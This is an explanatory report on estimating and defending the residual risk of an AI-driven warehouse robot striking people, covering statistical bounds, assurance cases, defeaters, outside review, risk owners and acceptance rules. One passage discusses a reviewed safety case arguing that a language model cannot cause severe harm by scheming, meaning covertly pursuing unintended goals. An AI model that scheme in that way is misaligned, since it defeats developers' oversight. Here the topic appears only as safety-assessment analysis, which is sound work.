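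With these beliefs alone, no number of clean crossings can support a claim better than ε. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one measure may not be the worst for another. An assessor who estimates the average failure rate using the prior from the confidence calculation may get a result that is too optimistic.

Making a smaller claim also reduces the evidence needed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft can enter service without enough evidence to cover its whole lifetime. The first claim can cover a few aircraft for six months, and their record can support the next claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities for this kind of prediction.

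By the 3/n rule, the 60-day pilot supports a claim that the expected number of contacts in the next 20 working days is at most one. After three years without a contact, that limit would fall to 0.08. But the people in the aisle bear the risk while the operator collects this evidence.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A simulator with a consistent error can still be useful if engineers measure the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both in reality and in simulation, using the same set-up each time. They then correct a much larger set of simulations:

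> estimate = average of (real − simulated) over n paired trials + average simulated result over N further trials

Suppose the robot avoids a dummy in 80% of 200 real trials and in 88% of the matching simulations, so the correction is −8 percentage points. If it avoids the dummy in 90% of 5,000 further simulations, the estimate for the real robot is 82%.

The trials have to be a random sample of the conditions the operator cares about. In experiments with two robot policies, the method saved 20–25% of the real trials. It saves none if the simulator is too inaccurate, as in an example Badithela and colleagues give. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to fine manipulation.

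The method estimates average performance, so it helps little with rare injuries. If 200 paired trials contain no contacts, the correction is zero, but a kind of contact that the simulator can't reproduce could still occur in up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of real crossings. More simulations would not reduce that figure. The operator could better use the method to estimate how often demands occur, since demands are common enough to appear in the paired trials.

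### From one pilot to many sites

A company that wants to use its pilot results at other warehouses needs to know how much they change along the way. Yang and colleagues compare the average result μ at each stage, from the first test (stage 0) to the full fleet (stage K):

> |μ₀ − μ_K| ≤ |μ₀ − μ₁| + |μ₁ − μ₂| + … + |μ_(K−1) − μ_K|

The total change can't exceed the sum of the changes between stages, and it can be smaller if an improvement at one stage offsets a loss at another. In the survey's example, success falls from 94% to 91%, then 89%, and then 82% in the fleet. The largest loss, 7 points, comes at the last stage. The fleet's average also hides a large difference between its three sites, which score 88%, 86% and 72%.

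This shows a company where to investigate, but only after the robots are at work, and it can't identify the cause. It also works better for success rates than for injuries. If each pilot is too short to measure the injury rate, the company can't measure how that rate changes between pilots either.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new evidence a second site needs. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the safety claim there. If assessors are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, they need no additional miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million. At 80% confidence they need about 170 million, more than the first city required, because they had good reasons to expect the car to be safe in the first city but have only the comparison between the cities to support the claim in the second. *Reusing Operational Evidence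 After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city.

The operator would need to be very sure that a second warehouse is safer than the first before using that comparison in place of new tests, even if the second has wider aisles.

### Whether to use numbers

Engineers disagree about how much of this belongs in a safety argument for a learned system. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues for setting a well-defined limit on the probability of failure and using statistical methods to prove progress towards it. It says that tests without such guarantees are too weak, and that a clear limit would let companies deploy these systems on a large scale.

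Others put less trust in the result. According to a Bureau of Indian Standards guide to machinery risk assessment, the benefit comes from "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results". In the talk abstract *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, Fränzle calls knowledge of why learned perception fails fragmentary and questions whether statistical testing is as simple an alternative as it seems. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million tickets probably won't include the grand prize, even though that prize matters more than any other result.

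These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as "0.0703 contacts a year". The aisle example produced bounds of 12.5 and 0.07 for the same robot, and both followed correctly from their evidence and assumptions. Neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know how the operator calculated it.

Words alone are worse than numbers for making decisions. "Low risk" could mean one injury in ten years or one in a thousand years. Two managers could agree that the risk is low while expecting very different numbers of injuries, and it would be hard to show later that either was wrong. Vague wording also hides the difference in risk between a quiet aisle and a busy one.

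The operator should use rounded numbers where people have counted something, and show which inputs affect the estimate most. Unknown faults and deliberate misuse are better described in words, because a made-up probability would make the total look more precise than it is. The owner decides separately whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

### A model statement

Suppose 16 of the 24 demands in the pilot involved the 30 pickers, who made 2,160 of the crossings. The other 8 involved the two cleaners, who made 240. The operator can calculate a bound for each group in the same way as before, provided the staged stops included a cleaner's trolley. The statement might then read:

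| Part | Residual risk from the robot striking a person in aisle 7 |
|---|---|
| Rate and unit | No more than 0.05 contacts a year among the 30 pickers together, and no more than 0.03 a year among the two cleaners together |
| Exposure | 9,000 crossings a year by pickers and 1,000 by cleaners |
| Uncertainty | Each rate is an upper bound with at least 90% confidence, if demands are independent and the staged stops resemble real ones; the estimate is most sensitive to people whom the scanner cannot see |
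| Severity | About 500 newtons by calculation, at up to 0.5 metres per second; bruising likely, a fracture possible |
| Evidence | A 60-day pilot with overhead video, and 6,000 staged stops without a failure |
| Not assessed | Being pinned against a rack, falls after a light contact, deliberate misuse, cyberattacks, and faults that disable the scanner and brakes together |

The highest risk consistent with the figures is about nine times as high for each cleaner as for each picker. Part of that difference comes from having only 240 crossings to judge by, so a longer pilot during cleaning hours might reduce it. The risk of trapped hands needs a separate statement because the injury, the people exposed and the evidence all differ.

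## Making the claim defensible

The operator now has a figure for the risk of the robot striking someone in aisle 7, but everyone who helped to produce it wants the robot to start work. The supplier wants the sale, the integrator wants to finish the job, and the shift manager is short of staff. A claim is defensible if it can withstand challenge from someone who knows enough to ask what a laser scanner can miss and has no stake in the approval.

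People have better grounds for believing a claim after a serious attempt to refute it has failed. A defensible claim can still be wrong, though, because the challenger may overlook the same thing as everyone else.

### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The record of 6,000 staged stops is evidence, but without an argument, a reader can't tell why tests with a dummy should apply to a year of work among people.

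A small case for the aisle, using the bounds from the pilot, might look like this:

- **Claim:** the robot will strike people in aisle 7 no more than 0.07 times a year on average.
- **Argument:** a strike can happen only if the robot keeps heading for someone and then fails to stop in time. Multiplying those two rates by 10,000 crossings gives the expected number of strikes.
- **Sub-claim A:** the robot keeps heading for someone in no more than 1.4% of crossings. The evidence is overhead video of 2,400 crossings.
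- **Sub-claim B:** when that happens, the robot fails to stop in time in no more than 1 in 2,000 cases. The evidence is 6,000 staged stops without a failure.
- **Sub-claim C:** the pilot and the staged stops resemble a working year. The evidence is a comparison of floors, loads, people and working hours.

Sub-claim C is what *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls a side claim, a statement that justifies the argument itself. It is easy to leave out because it adds no number to the calculation.

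This case covers only one hazard. Safety engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The full case would therefore need branches for trapped hands and for people pinned against a rack. It could also include smaller cases from suppliers, such as one for the scanner.

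### Three approaches

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, provides a template for a whole safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the ethical, engineering and technical arguments. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

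The template has an ethical argument at the top and an argument about the whole system below it. The system argument builds on SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues on finding hazardous scenarios. Further arguments cover the AI models, with one version for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. A vision-language-action model adapted from a general-purpose model might need both versions.

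The ethical argument requires the operator to show that benefits, tolerable risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. It also rules out roles in which a group bears risk but gets no benefit. In the aisle, the upper bound on risk is about nine times as high for each cleaner as for each picker, and the robot may spare the pickers some lifting but do nothing for the cleaners. The operator could park the robot while the cleaners work.

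BIG also covers how people actually do their jobs. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where the rules require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency the doctor may write it afterwards. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay treatment.

BIG leaves the assessor to decide what counts as equitable or tolerable. Habli and colleagues accept that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, so two careful assessors could disagree about the cleaners.

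In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) apply BIG to industrial robots, including autonomous factory vehicles and humanoids. They present assurance as a foundation for adopting such robots, not a barrier to it. Factory vehicles and humanoids would need quite different system arguments, since a humanoid may fall over if it loses power.

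Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), concentrates on whether the reasoning in an assurance case is sound. They ask for a plain-language explanation of why a system has the properties claimed for it, rigorous logic, and a systematic search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case. The search is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Authors can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe enough.

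An assessor using Assurance 2.0 considers how well the evidence supports the claim, whether anyone has found defeaters, and which doubts remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists several kinds of remaining doubt, including the logic, the quality of the evidence, and outside conditions the developer can't control. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The assessor has to judge which doubts are credible and when to stop looking for more.

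Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much "credit" an assurance case takes for the good behaviour of its AI. In the aisle, sub-claim B depends mainly on the scanner and brakes, while sub-claim A depends on the AI model steering around people. If the model headed for someone at every crossing, the bound would rise from 0.07 to 5 strikes a year (10,000 × 0.0005). The case therefore relies on the model to reduce the risk by a factor of about 70.

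UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles. Developers must produce a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, and someone independent must assess it. The standard also calls for safety measurements while the product is in use. It sets no acceptable level of risk or pass mark for tests. An assessor can easily check whether a case covers maintenance, but has to use judgment to decide how well it does so.

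| Approach | What it demands | What the assessor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| BIG | Connected arguments about ethics, the whole system and its AI models | Whether people share the risks and benefits fairly |
| Assurance 2.0 | Rigorous reasoning, an active search for defeaters and a record of remaining doubts | Which doubts are credible, and which are small enough to leave |
| UL 4600 | A safety case covering listed topics, an independent assessment and measurements in use | Whether each answer is good enough, and how much risk to allow |

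An operator could use BIG to organise the case, UL 4600's lists to look for gaps, and Assurance 2.0's methods to challenge the result.

### The pilot had no night shift

Suppose a reviewer notices that the pilot ran only during the day. The operator plans to move some picking to a night shift, which will have 2,000 of the year's 10,000 crossings. Night staff may be more tired, and more of them may be temporary.

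*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A video of the robot running into a dummy at night would be a rebutting defeater. The missing night shift is an undercutting defeater because it weakens sub-claim C without showing that the robot is dangerous.

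The operator can work out how much the doubt matters by assuming the worst about sub-claim A. Suppose the robot headed for someone at every night crossing, and the staged stops still represented how well it brakes. The bound would be:

> 8,000 × 0.014 × 0.0005 + 2,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.06 strikes a year

This is very unlikely, but the daytime video can't rule it out. The operator can't keep the 0.07 figure for the whole year without addressing that doubt.

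The operator could gather more evidence by running a supervised pilot for 60 nights, with 8 crossings a night. If video showed the robot heading for someone in 5 of the 480 crossings, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 2.2%. The night shift would then add 2,000 × 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.022 strikes a year to the daytime figure of 0.056, so the claim would have to rise from 0.07 to about 0.08. The guaranteed confidence would also fall from 90% to 85%, because the claim would depend on three 95% bounds instead of two.

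The operator would also need a reason to think the results from the staged stops apply at night. The laser scanner doesn't need the lights on, but condensation on a cold floor could lengthen the braking distance. Repeating some of the stops at night would help check this.

The operator could make a narrower claim by limiting the robot to the day shift and having it lock itself at 10 p.m. The remaining 8,000 crossings give a bound of about 0.06 strikes a year without further tests. The warehouse would lose the robot's night work, and someone would have to make sure nobody overrides the lock in a busy December.

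The operator could run the robot at night and record the doubt as unresolved. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that for a safety-critical system, someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from any remaining defeater. In the aisle, the operator would have to accept a bound 15 times as high as the original, which would be hard to defend when a night pilot is possible.

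If the only night work were stocktaking, with 24 crossings a year, the same worst-case assumption would add 24 × 0.0005 = 0.012 strikes a year, so accepting the doubt would be reasonable. The reviewer can say how large the doubt is, but the owner must decide whether to accept it.

The operator needs to record the reasons for whatever it decides. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this in *Defeater Cards*, based on 46 papers and their own experience. The form records who raised a doubt and how, the system version, where the doubt applies, why it matters, the response, the remaining risk, and what should trigger another review. They also recommend keeping rejected doubts. If the operator chose the narrower claim, the form could say that any plan for night work reopens the question, which would help a manager who arrives two years later and sees an idle robot. They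 have tried the form on only two case studies so far.

Published examples of recorded doubts, or defeaters, are rare. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search for papers from 2004 to 2024 that often found partial assurance cases with no defeaters. The researchers ended up with six safety arguments, including some of their own. Companies may record more doubts in private.

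### Evidence from the same source

Suppose the operator has three reports from different companies, each concluding that the robot brakes in time with a full load. If the braking is adequate, each report has a 90% chance of being favourable. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Assuming a 50% chance beforehand that the braking is inadequate, one favourable report lowers that chance to 10%.

If the reports are independent, each favourable one multiplies the odds that the braking is adequate by nine. Three favourable reports give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so the chance of inadequate braking is about 1 in 730.

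Now suppose all three companies used the same simulator. If braking is inadequate, there is a 5% chance that an error in the simulator hides the problem and makes every report favourable. Otherwise, each report has about a 5.3% chance of being favourable by mistake, so the total for each is still 10%. The chance of three favourable reports despite inadequate braking is:

> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

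If braking is adequate, the chance of three favourable reports is still 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The odds that braking is adequate are therefore only about 15 to 1. The second and third reports have reduced the chance that it is inadequate from 10% to about 6%.

One simulation and one independent brake test in the aisle, each equally reliable, would give much better odds, 81 to 1. An operator with money for one more study should usually choose a different kind.

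Shared data can cause the same problem, for example if two analysts use the same 2,400 crossings. Shared authors can too, because they may make the same assumption in every report.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* separates safety evidence into formal, statistical and empirical kinds. Combining them helps because they tend to fail in different ways. The operator can list the data, simulator and authors behind each result, and treat results that share any of these as partly the same evidence.

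### What an outside reviewer adds

Barrett and colleagues' review gives a detailed account of what outsiders can find in a safety case. They examined one in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months.

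DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that its model lacked at least one of these. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

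The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. Similarly, a benchmark score gives the operator of the aisle robot stronger support for a claim about the benchmark tasks than for a claim about how the robot will behave in use.

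The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had written it only as research. Bloomfield also helped write the review and create Assurance 2.0. The finding that DeepMind's case broke Assurance 2.0's rules is therefore less persuasive than the counter-examples, which anyone can check.

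Barrett and colleagues recommend that each reviewer, working alone, list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list or discussing the harms as a group. A reviewer of the aisle robot could walk through the warehouse and talk to the staff before opening the safety case. Asking when people work there would probably have revealed the night shift.

A reviewer who gets paid only if the robot starts work has a stake in approving it, whichever company they work for. The operator should agree a fee that doesn't depend on the reviewer's conclusion.

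Four person-months would be a lot of work for one aisle. A company with many sites could pay for one thorough review of the shared evidence, followed by a few days at each site. Reading the case is also slow. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that reviewers may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, written by people who assume that readers know the system as well as they do. The paper explores using language models to review assurance cases, which could save time, but a model from the same family as the one that drafted the case might miss the same errors.

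### Whether assurance cases work

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor. According to Habli and colleagues, other British industries followed after disasters, as offshore oil did after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988 and high-rise housing did after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them because they seem sensible.

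Researchers rarely see complete assurance cases because companies keep them confidential, so much of the evidence comes from asking the people who write them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners. Seventeen said that assessing their confidence in a case had helped their projects. Only six described using the results to support a decision to deploy a system. Others used them to explain a case to managers or to improve it.

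The practitioners mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that calculate a confidence score for a whole argument, and only two had used one on a real system. Diemert and colleagues cite work by Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce published examples of such methods and either had little success or got implausible results. These are good reasons not to tell the owner that a case is "86% convincing", but they don't rule out stating a bound on the rate of contact, which engineers can derive from counted crossings and stops.

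The interviews can't show whether assurance cases prevent injuries. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and people who build assurance cases for a living may overestimate their value. A fair comparison would need similar systems with and without assurance cases, and would probably take years because serious accidents are rare.

Controlled experiments have so far addressed narrower questions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the choice of notation affects the structure of a safety argument. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes an experiment on whether a standard way of laying out arguments helped people evaluate and communicate the arguments in two articles. Neither experiment measured whether reviewers of a safety case find more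 of the faults that could hurt someone.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined work on the safety case. The contractor handed over the case with about 40% of the hazards still open. An independent adviser signed off the work without reading the contractor's reports.

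Habli and colleagues cite the inquiry as a warning that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. The safety case and an independent adviser did not protect the crew, and the paperwork may have made people overconfident. The operator could make the same mistake by reasoning that the robot must be safe because 50 other warehouses use it. One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, but it gives the owner a reason to ask which hazards remain open and whether the reviewer has read the evidence.

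### The dispute over AI safety cases

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize them for using the name without much of the method. They argue that if safety cases deserve trust because of their record in nuclear power or aviation, AI developers have to use the techniques behind that record.

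Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of the safety work on frontier AI starts too late. It assesses whether a finished model is safe to release, often by testing for dangerous abilities. They want AI developers to begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. In aviation, engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument.

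Critics also fault the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed by evidence, with no argument connecting the two. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which compares frontier AI safety cases with safety engineering, also notes a surprising departure from the usual practice of listing hazards first.

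Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This seems right in principle, but the Nimrod case shows that people can write a safety case without thinking much about the risks.

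No direct reply to the critique appears to have been published, but Lee and colleagues had already argued for departing from older practice. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on predictable systems with fixed designs and known ways of failing. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may update the model in ways the user doesn't control. Lee and colleagues therefore propose new safety case templates for AI, including some for comparing its risks with those of an existing system and for dealing with updates.

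Both sides have a point, but they disagree less about a warehouse robot than about a general-purpose chatbot. The operator can list the hazards in one aisle, measure the brakes and build the case around them, as safety engineers have done for decades. Lee and colleagues' objection applies mainly to sub-claim A. If the supplier changes the AI model, the pilot video will no longer show how often the robot heads for people.

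## Naming who accepts and answers for the risk

An outside reviewer can tell the operator how well the evidence supports the risk estimate for aisle 7, but can't decide whether the robot's work is worth up to 0.05 harmful contacts a year among the pickers and 0.03 among the cleaners. Once the protective measures are in place, someone has to accept the remaining risk, pay to reduce it further, or keep the robot switched off. If nobody decides, the robot will probably start work anyway because the integrator has finished installing it.

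Someone with the authority to commit the organisation has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. More testing can't settle this, because the answer depends on the organisation. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is entirely free of risk, and they judge what remains against operational requirements, policy and the organisation's tolerance for risk.

### What an owner needs

ISO's vocabulary for risk management defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". It would be unfair and useless to hold a site director accountable for every injury if the director needs permission from head office to stop the robot. An engineer at the supplier may be able to disable the robot remotely, but isn't accountable to anyone in the warehouse.

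The owner of a deployment claim also needs to understand the claim's limits and have the money and staff to act on them. The owner doesn't have to calculate the bound on contacts, but should understand that it leaves out people pinned against a rack and depends on the scanner having a clear view. A shift manager sees the aisle every day and can stop the robot for an hour, but probably can't buy another sensor or refuse to start a night shift.

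ISO's definition allows the risk owner to be a person or an entity, and the operator has reasons to name both. A company can pay compensation and will still exist after its managers leave, but a particular person has to read the safety case and sign it. When that person leaves, their successor should read the case and sign it again.

### Accountability, tasks, liability and insurance

Suppose the robot's brakes are worn, and it hits a cleaner and breaks their wrist. The maintenance contractor was responsible for checking the brakes. Owners can delegate tasks like this but are still accountable for the decision to accept the risk, so the owner has to explain why the robot was running and why relying on the contractor was reasonable.

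Legal liability is separate and depends on statutes, contracts and court findings. The supplier might have to pay because the brakes were defective, even if the owner made a poor decision. An insurer might then pay on the supplier's behalf. The contractor, owner, supplier and insurer could be four different parties, all separate from the person whose wrist was broken.

Insurance transfers the cost of an injury but doesn't make the injury less likely. It can still affect the owner's decision because insurers charge more when they know less about a risk. If the average claim per contact is £20,000, a bound of 0.08 contacts a year implies expected claims of at most £1,600 a year. The 60-day pilot alone gave a bound of 12.5 contacts a year, or £250,000 in claims. An insurer with no record of claims for similar robots might charge somewhere in between, and the staged stopping tests could lower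 the premium enough to cover their own cost.

Insurance may also cover some people better than others. British employers must generally carry at least £5 million of cover for injuries to their own employees. If the cleaners work for another company, a claim against the warehouse would normally fall under its public liability policy, which the law doesn't usually require. In the United States, workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of who was at fault but generally stops them from suing their employer, so an injured picker may sue the robot's manufacturer or integrator instead.

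### Rules for accepting a risk

The owner needs a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, preferably chosen before seeing the estimate. Otherwise, the owner may be tempted to accept whatever level of risk the robot achieves.

In Britain the main rule is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An English court explained the test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may stop reducing the risk only when these would be grossly disproportionate to it.

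The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines ALARP with limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where risks are tolerable only if they are ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests boundaries, stated as each person's chance of death in a year:

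- above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk, the risk is normally unacceptable;
- below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.

To use these figures, the operator has to convert contacts into deaths. The upper bounds are 1 contact in 600 years for each picker and 1 in 67 years for each cleaner. If 1 contact in 1,000 were fatal, the annual chance of death would be at most about 1 in 600,000 for a picker and 1 in 67,000 for a cleaner. Both are in the middle region, so the operator has to ask what else it could reasonably do to reduce the risk.

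Suppose preventing one contact is worth £20,000, allowing for the small chance of death. Parking the robot while the cleaners work would cost £500 a year and prevent up to 0.03 contacts, worth £600, so the operator should do it. A ceiling camera that halved the pickers' risk would cost £6,000 a year and prevent up to 0.025 contacts, worth £500. The cost is 12 times the benefit, so the operator could probably argue that it is grossly disproportionate, although the law sets no fixed ratio. The argument would be much weaker if most similar warehouses had already installed such cameras, because HSE normally expects employers to follow established good practice.

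The boundaries are less exact than they look. HSE publishes them to explain how its inspectors evaluate risks and does not expect the average employer to read them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, argue that industry often gets such targets wrong. One likely mistake is to stop reducing the risk once it falls below 1 in 1,000, even though the search for reasonable improvements only begins at that point.

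Another rule compares the machine with the people it replaces. Suppose the company has 50 similar aisles where staff push totes on trolleys. The trolleys hit pickers with similar force about ten times a year, and a cleaner about once in five years. That is about 0.2 contacts per aisle per year, so the robot's bound of 0.08 is clearly lower.

This comparison depends on which workers the robot is compared with, because a robot that is safer than an average worker may still be less safe than a careful one. The total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Trolleys hit cleaners 0.004 times a year per aisle, while the robot's upper bound for cleaners is 0.03. The robot's true rate might be lower than the trolleys', but the operator can't show that from the evidence it has.

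The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as no more than 0.1 contacts per robot per year. It is easy to check and hard to relax under commercial pressure, but it is only as reliable as the science linking it to harm. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* gives an example from radiation protection. British rules from 1985 limited workers to 50 millisieverts a year because scientists estimated that this dose would cause a fatal cancer in about 1 person in 1,600, which was below an accepted limit of 1 in 1,000. Scientists later reappraised the underlying data, and the limit for most workers is now 20 millisieverts a year.

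The three rules can give different answers:

| Situation in the aisle | ALARP | Safer than trolleys | At most 0.1 contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.08 contacts a year, with a cheap improvement still available | Refuse until the operator makes the improvement | Accept | Accept |
| Up to 0.12 a year, and any further improvement would cost far too much | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Up to 0.08 a year, with no reasonable improvement left, but trolleys caused only 0.05 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

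A sensible owner could use a fixed threshold as a ceiling, apply ALARP below it, and use the comparison with people as a check. A British employer can't replace ALARP with either of the others, because the duty to do what is reasonably practicable comes from statute.

None of these rules fully deals with people who bear a risk and get nothing for it, as the cleaners do in the aisle. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* balances safety against the benefits that people would otherwise give up, and adds that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a similar concern, but the cleaners' risk is below that limit too, so the figures alone wouldn't protect them. Parking the robot during cleaning would remove the risk it poses to them, and would be fair even if it cost somewhat more than £600.

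### What each party can know and control

The operator is not the only party that could reduce the risk. The provider supplies the robot and its model, the integrator builds them into a working installation, and the deployer, here the warehouse operator, uses the result. Each can see and change different things:

| Party | What it can know | What it can control | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
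| Provider | How the model was trained, and faults found at other sites | Model versions, the robot's design, remote updates | Limits of use, known weaknesses, notice of updates |
| Integrator | How the scanner, brakes, gripper and software behave together | Scanner position, protected zone, commissioning tests | Test results, remaining hazards, maintenance rules |
| Deployer | Who crosses the aisle and when, and what people leave in it | Shifts, training, walking routes, whether the robot runs | Instructions to staff, and reports of near misses to the other two |

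One company may have more than one role. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) defines a user as the entity responsible for using robot applications, and notes that a user can also be any of the other parties. If the operator's own engineers fit a new gripper, they are doing an integrator's work and need an integrator's knowledge.

Providers usually hand on a risk through instructions. ISO's standard lists the subjects that a robot application's handbook should cover, including intended use, emergencies, maintenance, remote interventions and cybersecurity. A warning works only if the person who receives it can act on it. The operator is best placed to follow "Keep pallets out of the aisle", but cannot follow "Make sure the model does not mistake a person for a shelf", because only the provider can solve that problem. The owner should reject instructions like the second, or ask for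 a safeguard that works even when the model makes that mistake.

Contracts can cover what instructions leave out. Stanford Law School recommends that the parties agree on access for testing, technical documents, keeping evidence, notice of updates, cooperation after incidents, and authority to suspend operation. For the aisle, the contract might give the operator 30 days' notice of a new model and the right to refuse it. It might also require the integrator to keep the records of the 6,000 staged stops for as long as the robot works there.

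A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the provider indemnifies the operator against faults in the model, the operator may recover the cost of an injury from the provider. The operator still has duties to its staff, and the indemnity is worth little if the provider goes bankrupt. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

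The deployer is usually the best owner of the risk at a site, because it decides whether the robot runs and who is nearby when it does. Stanford Law School also expects the deployer to understand the whole product well enough to judge whether its risks are acceptable, however complex the supply chain is. If the provider won't disclose what the deployer needs to make that judgement, the deployer should refuse the robot. A provider that runs the robot as a service, with its own staff on site and full control over where it drives, might be a better owner. The warehouse would still have to accept the risk from its own people and pallets.

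### Higher risks, more senior signatures

The US military has a system for choosing who signs off on risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under this definition, a person decides whether a risk is acceptable, so that person's rank matters a great deal.

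Engineers first rate each possible accident by severity, in four categories from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A table converts the two ratings into a low, medium, serious or high risk. Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks need acceptance from a programme executive officer, and high risks from the component acquisition executive, who oversees buying for a whole military service or agency. The risk has to be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

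The categories can be applied to the aisle. With the robot parked during cleaning, it would cause at most 0.05 contacts a year, or 0.5 over ten years. Suppose the operator calls an accident "occasional" if it expects between 0.1 and 1 over the robot's life, and "remote" if it expects fewer than 0.1 but more than one in a million. The shares in this table are also invented.

| Result of a contact | Share of contacts | Expected in ten years | Severity and probability | Risk |
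|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise, no lost working day | About 3 in 4 | 0.375 | Negligible, occasional | Low |
| Fracture, with lost working days | About 1 in 4 | 0.125 | Marginal, occasional | Medium |
| Permanent partial disability | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | Critical, remote | Medium |
| Death | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | Catastrophic, remote | Serious |

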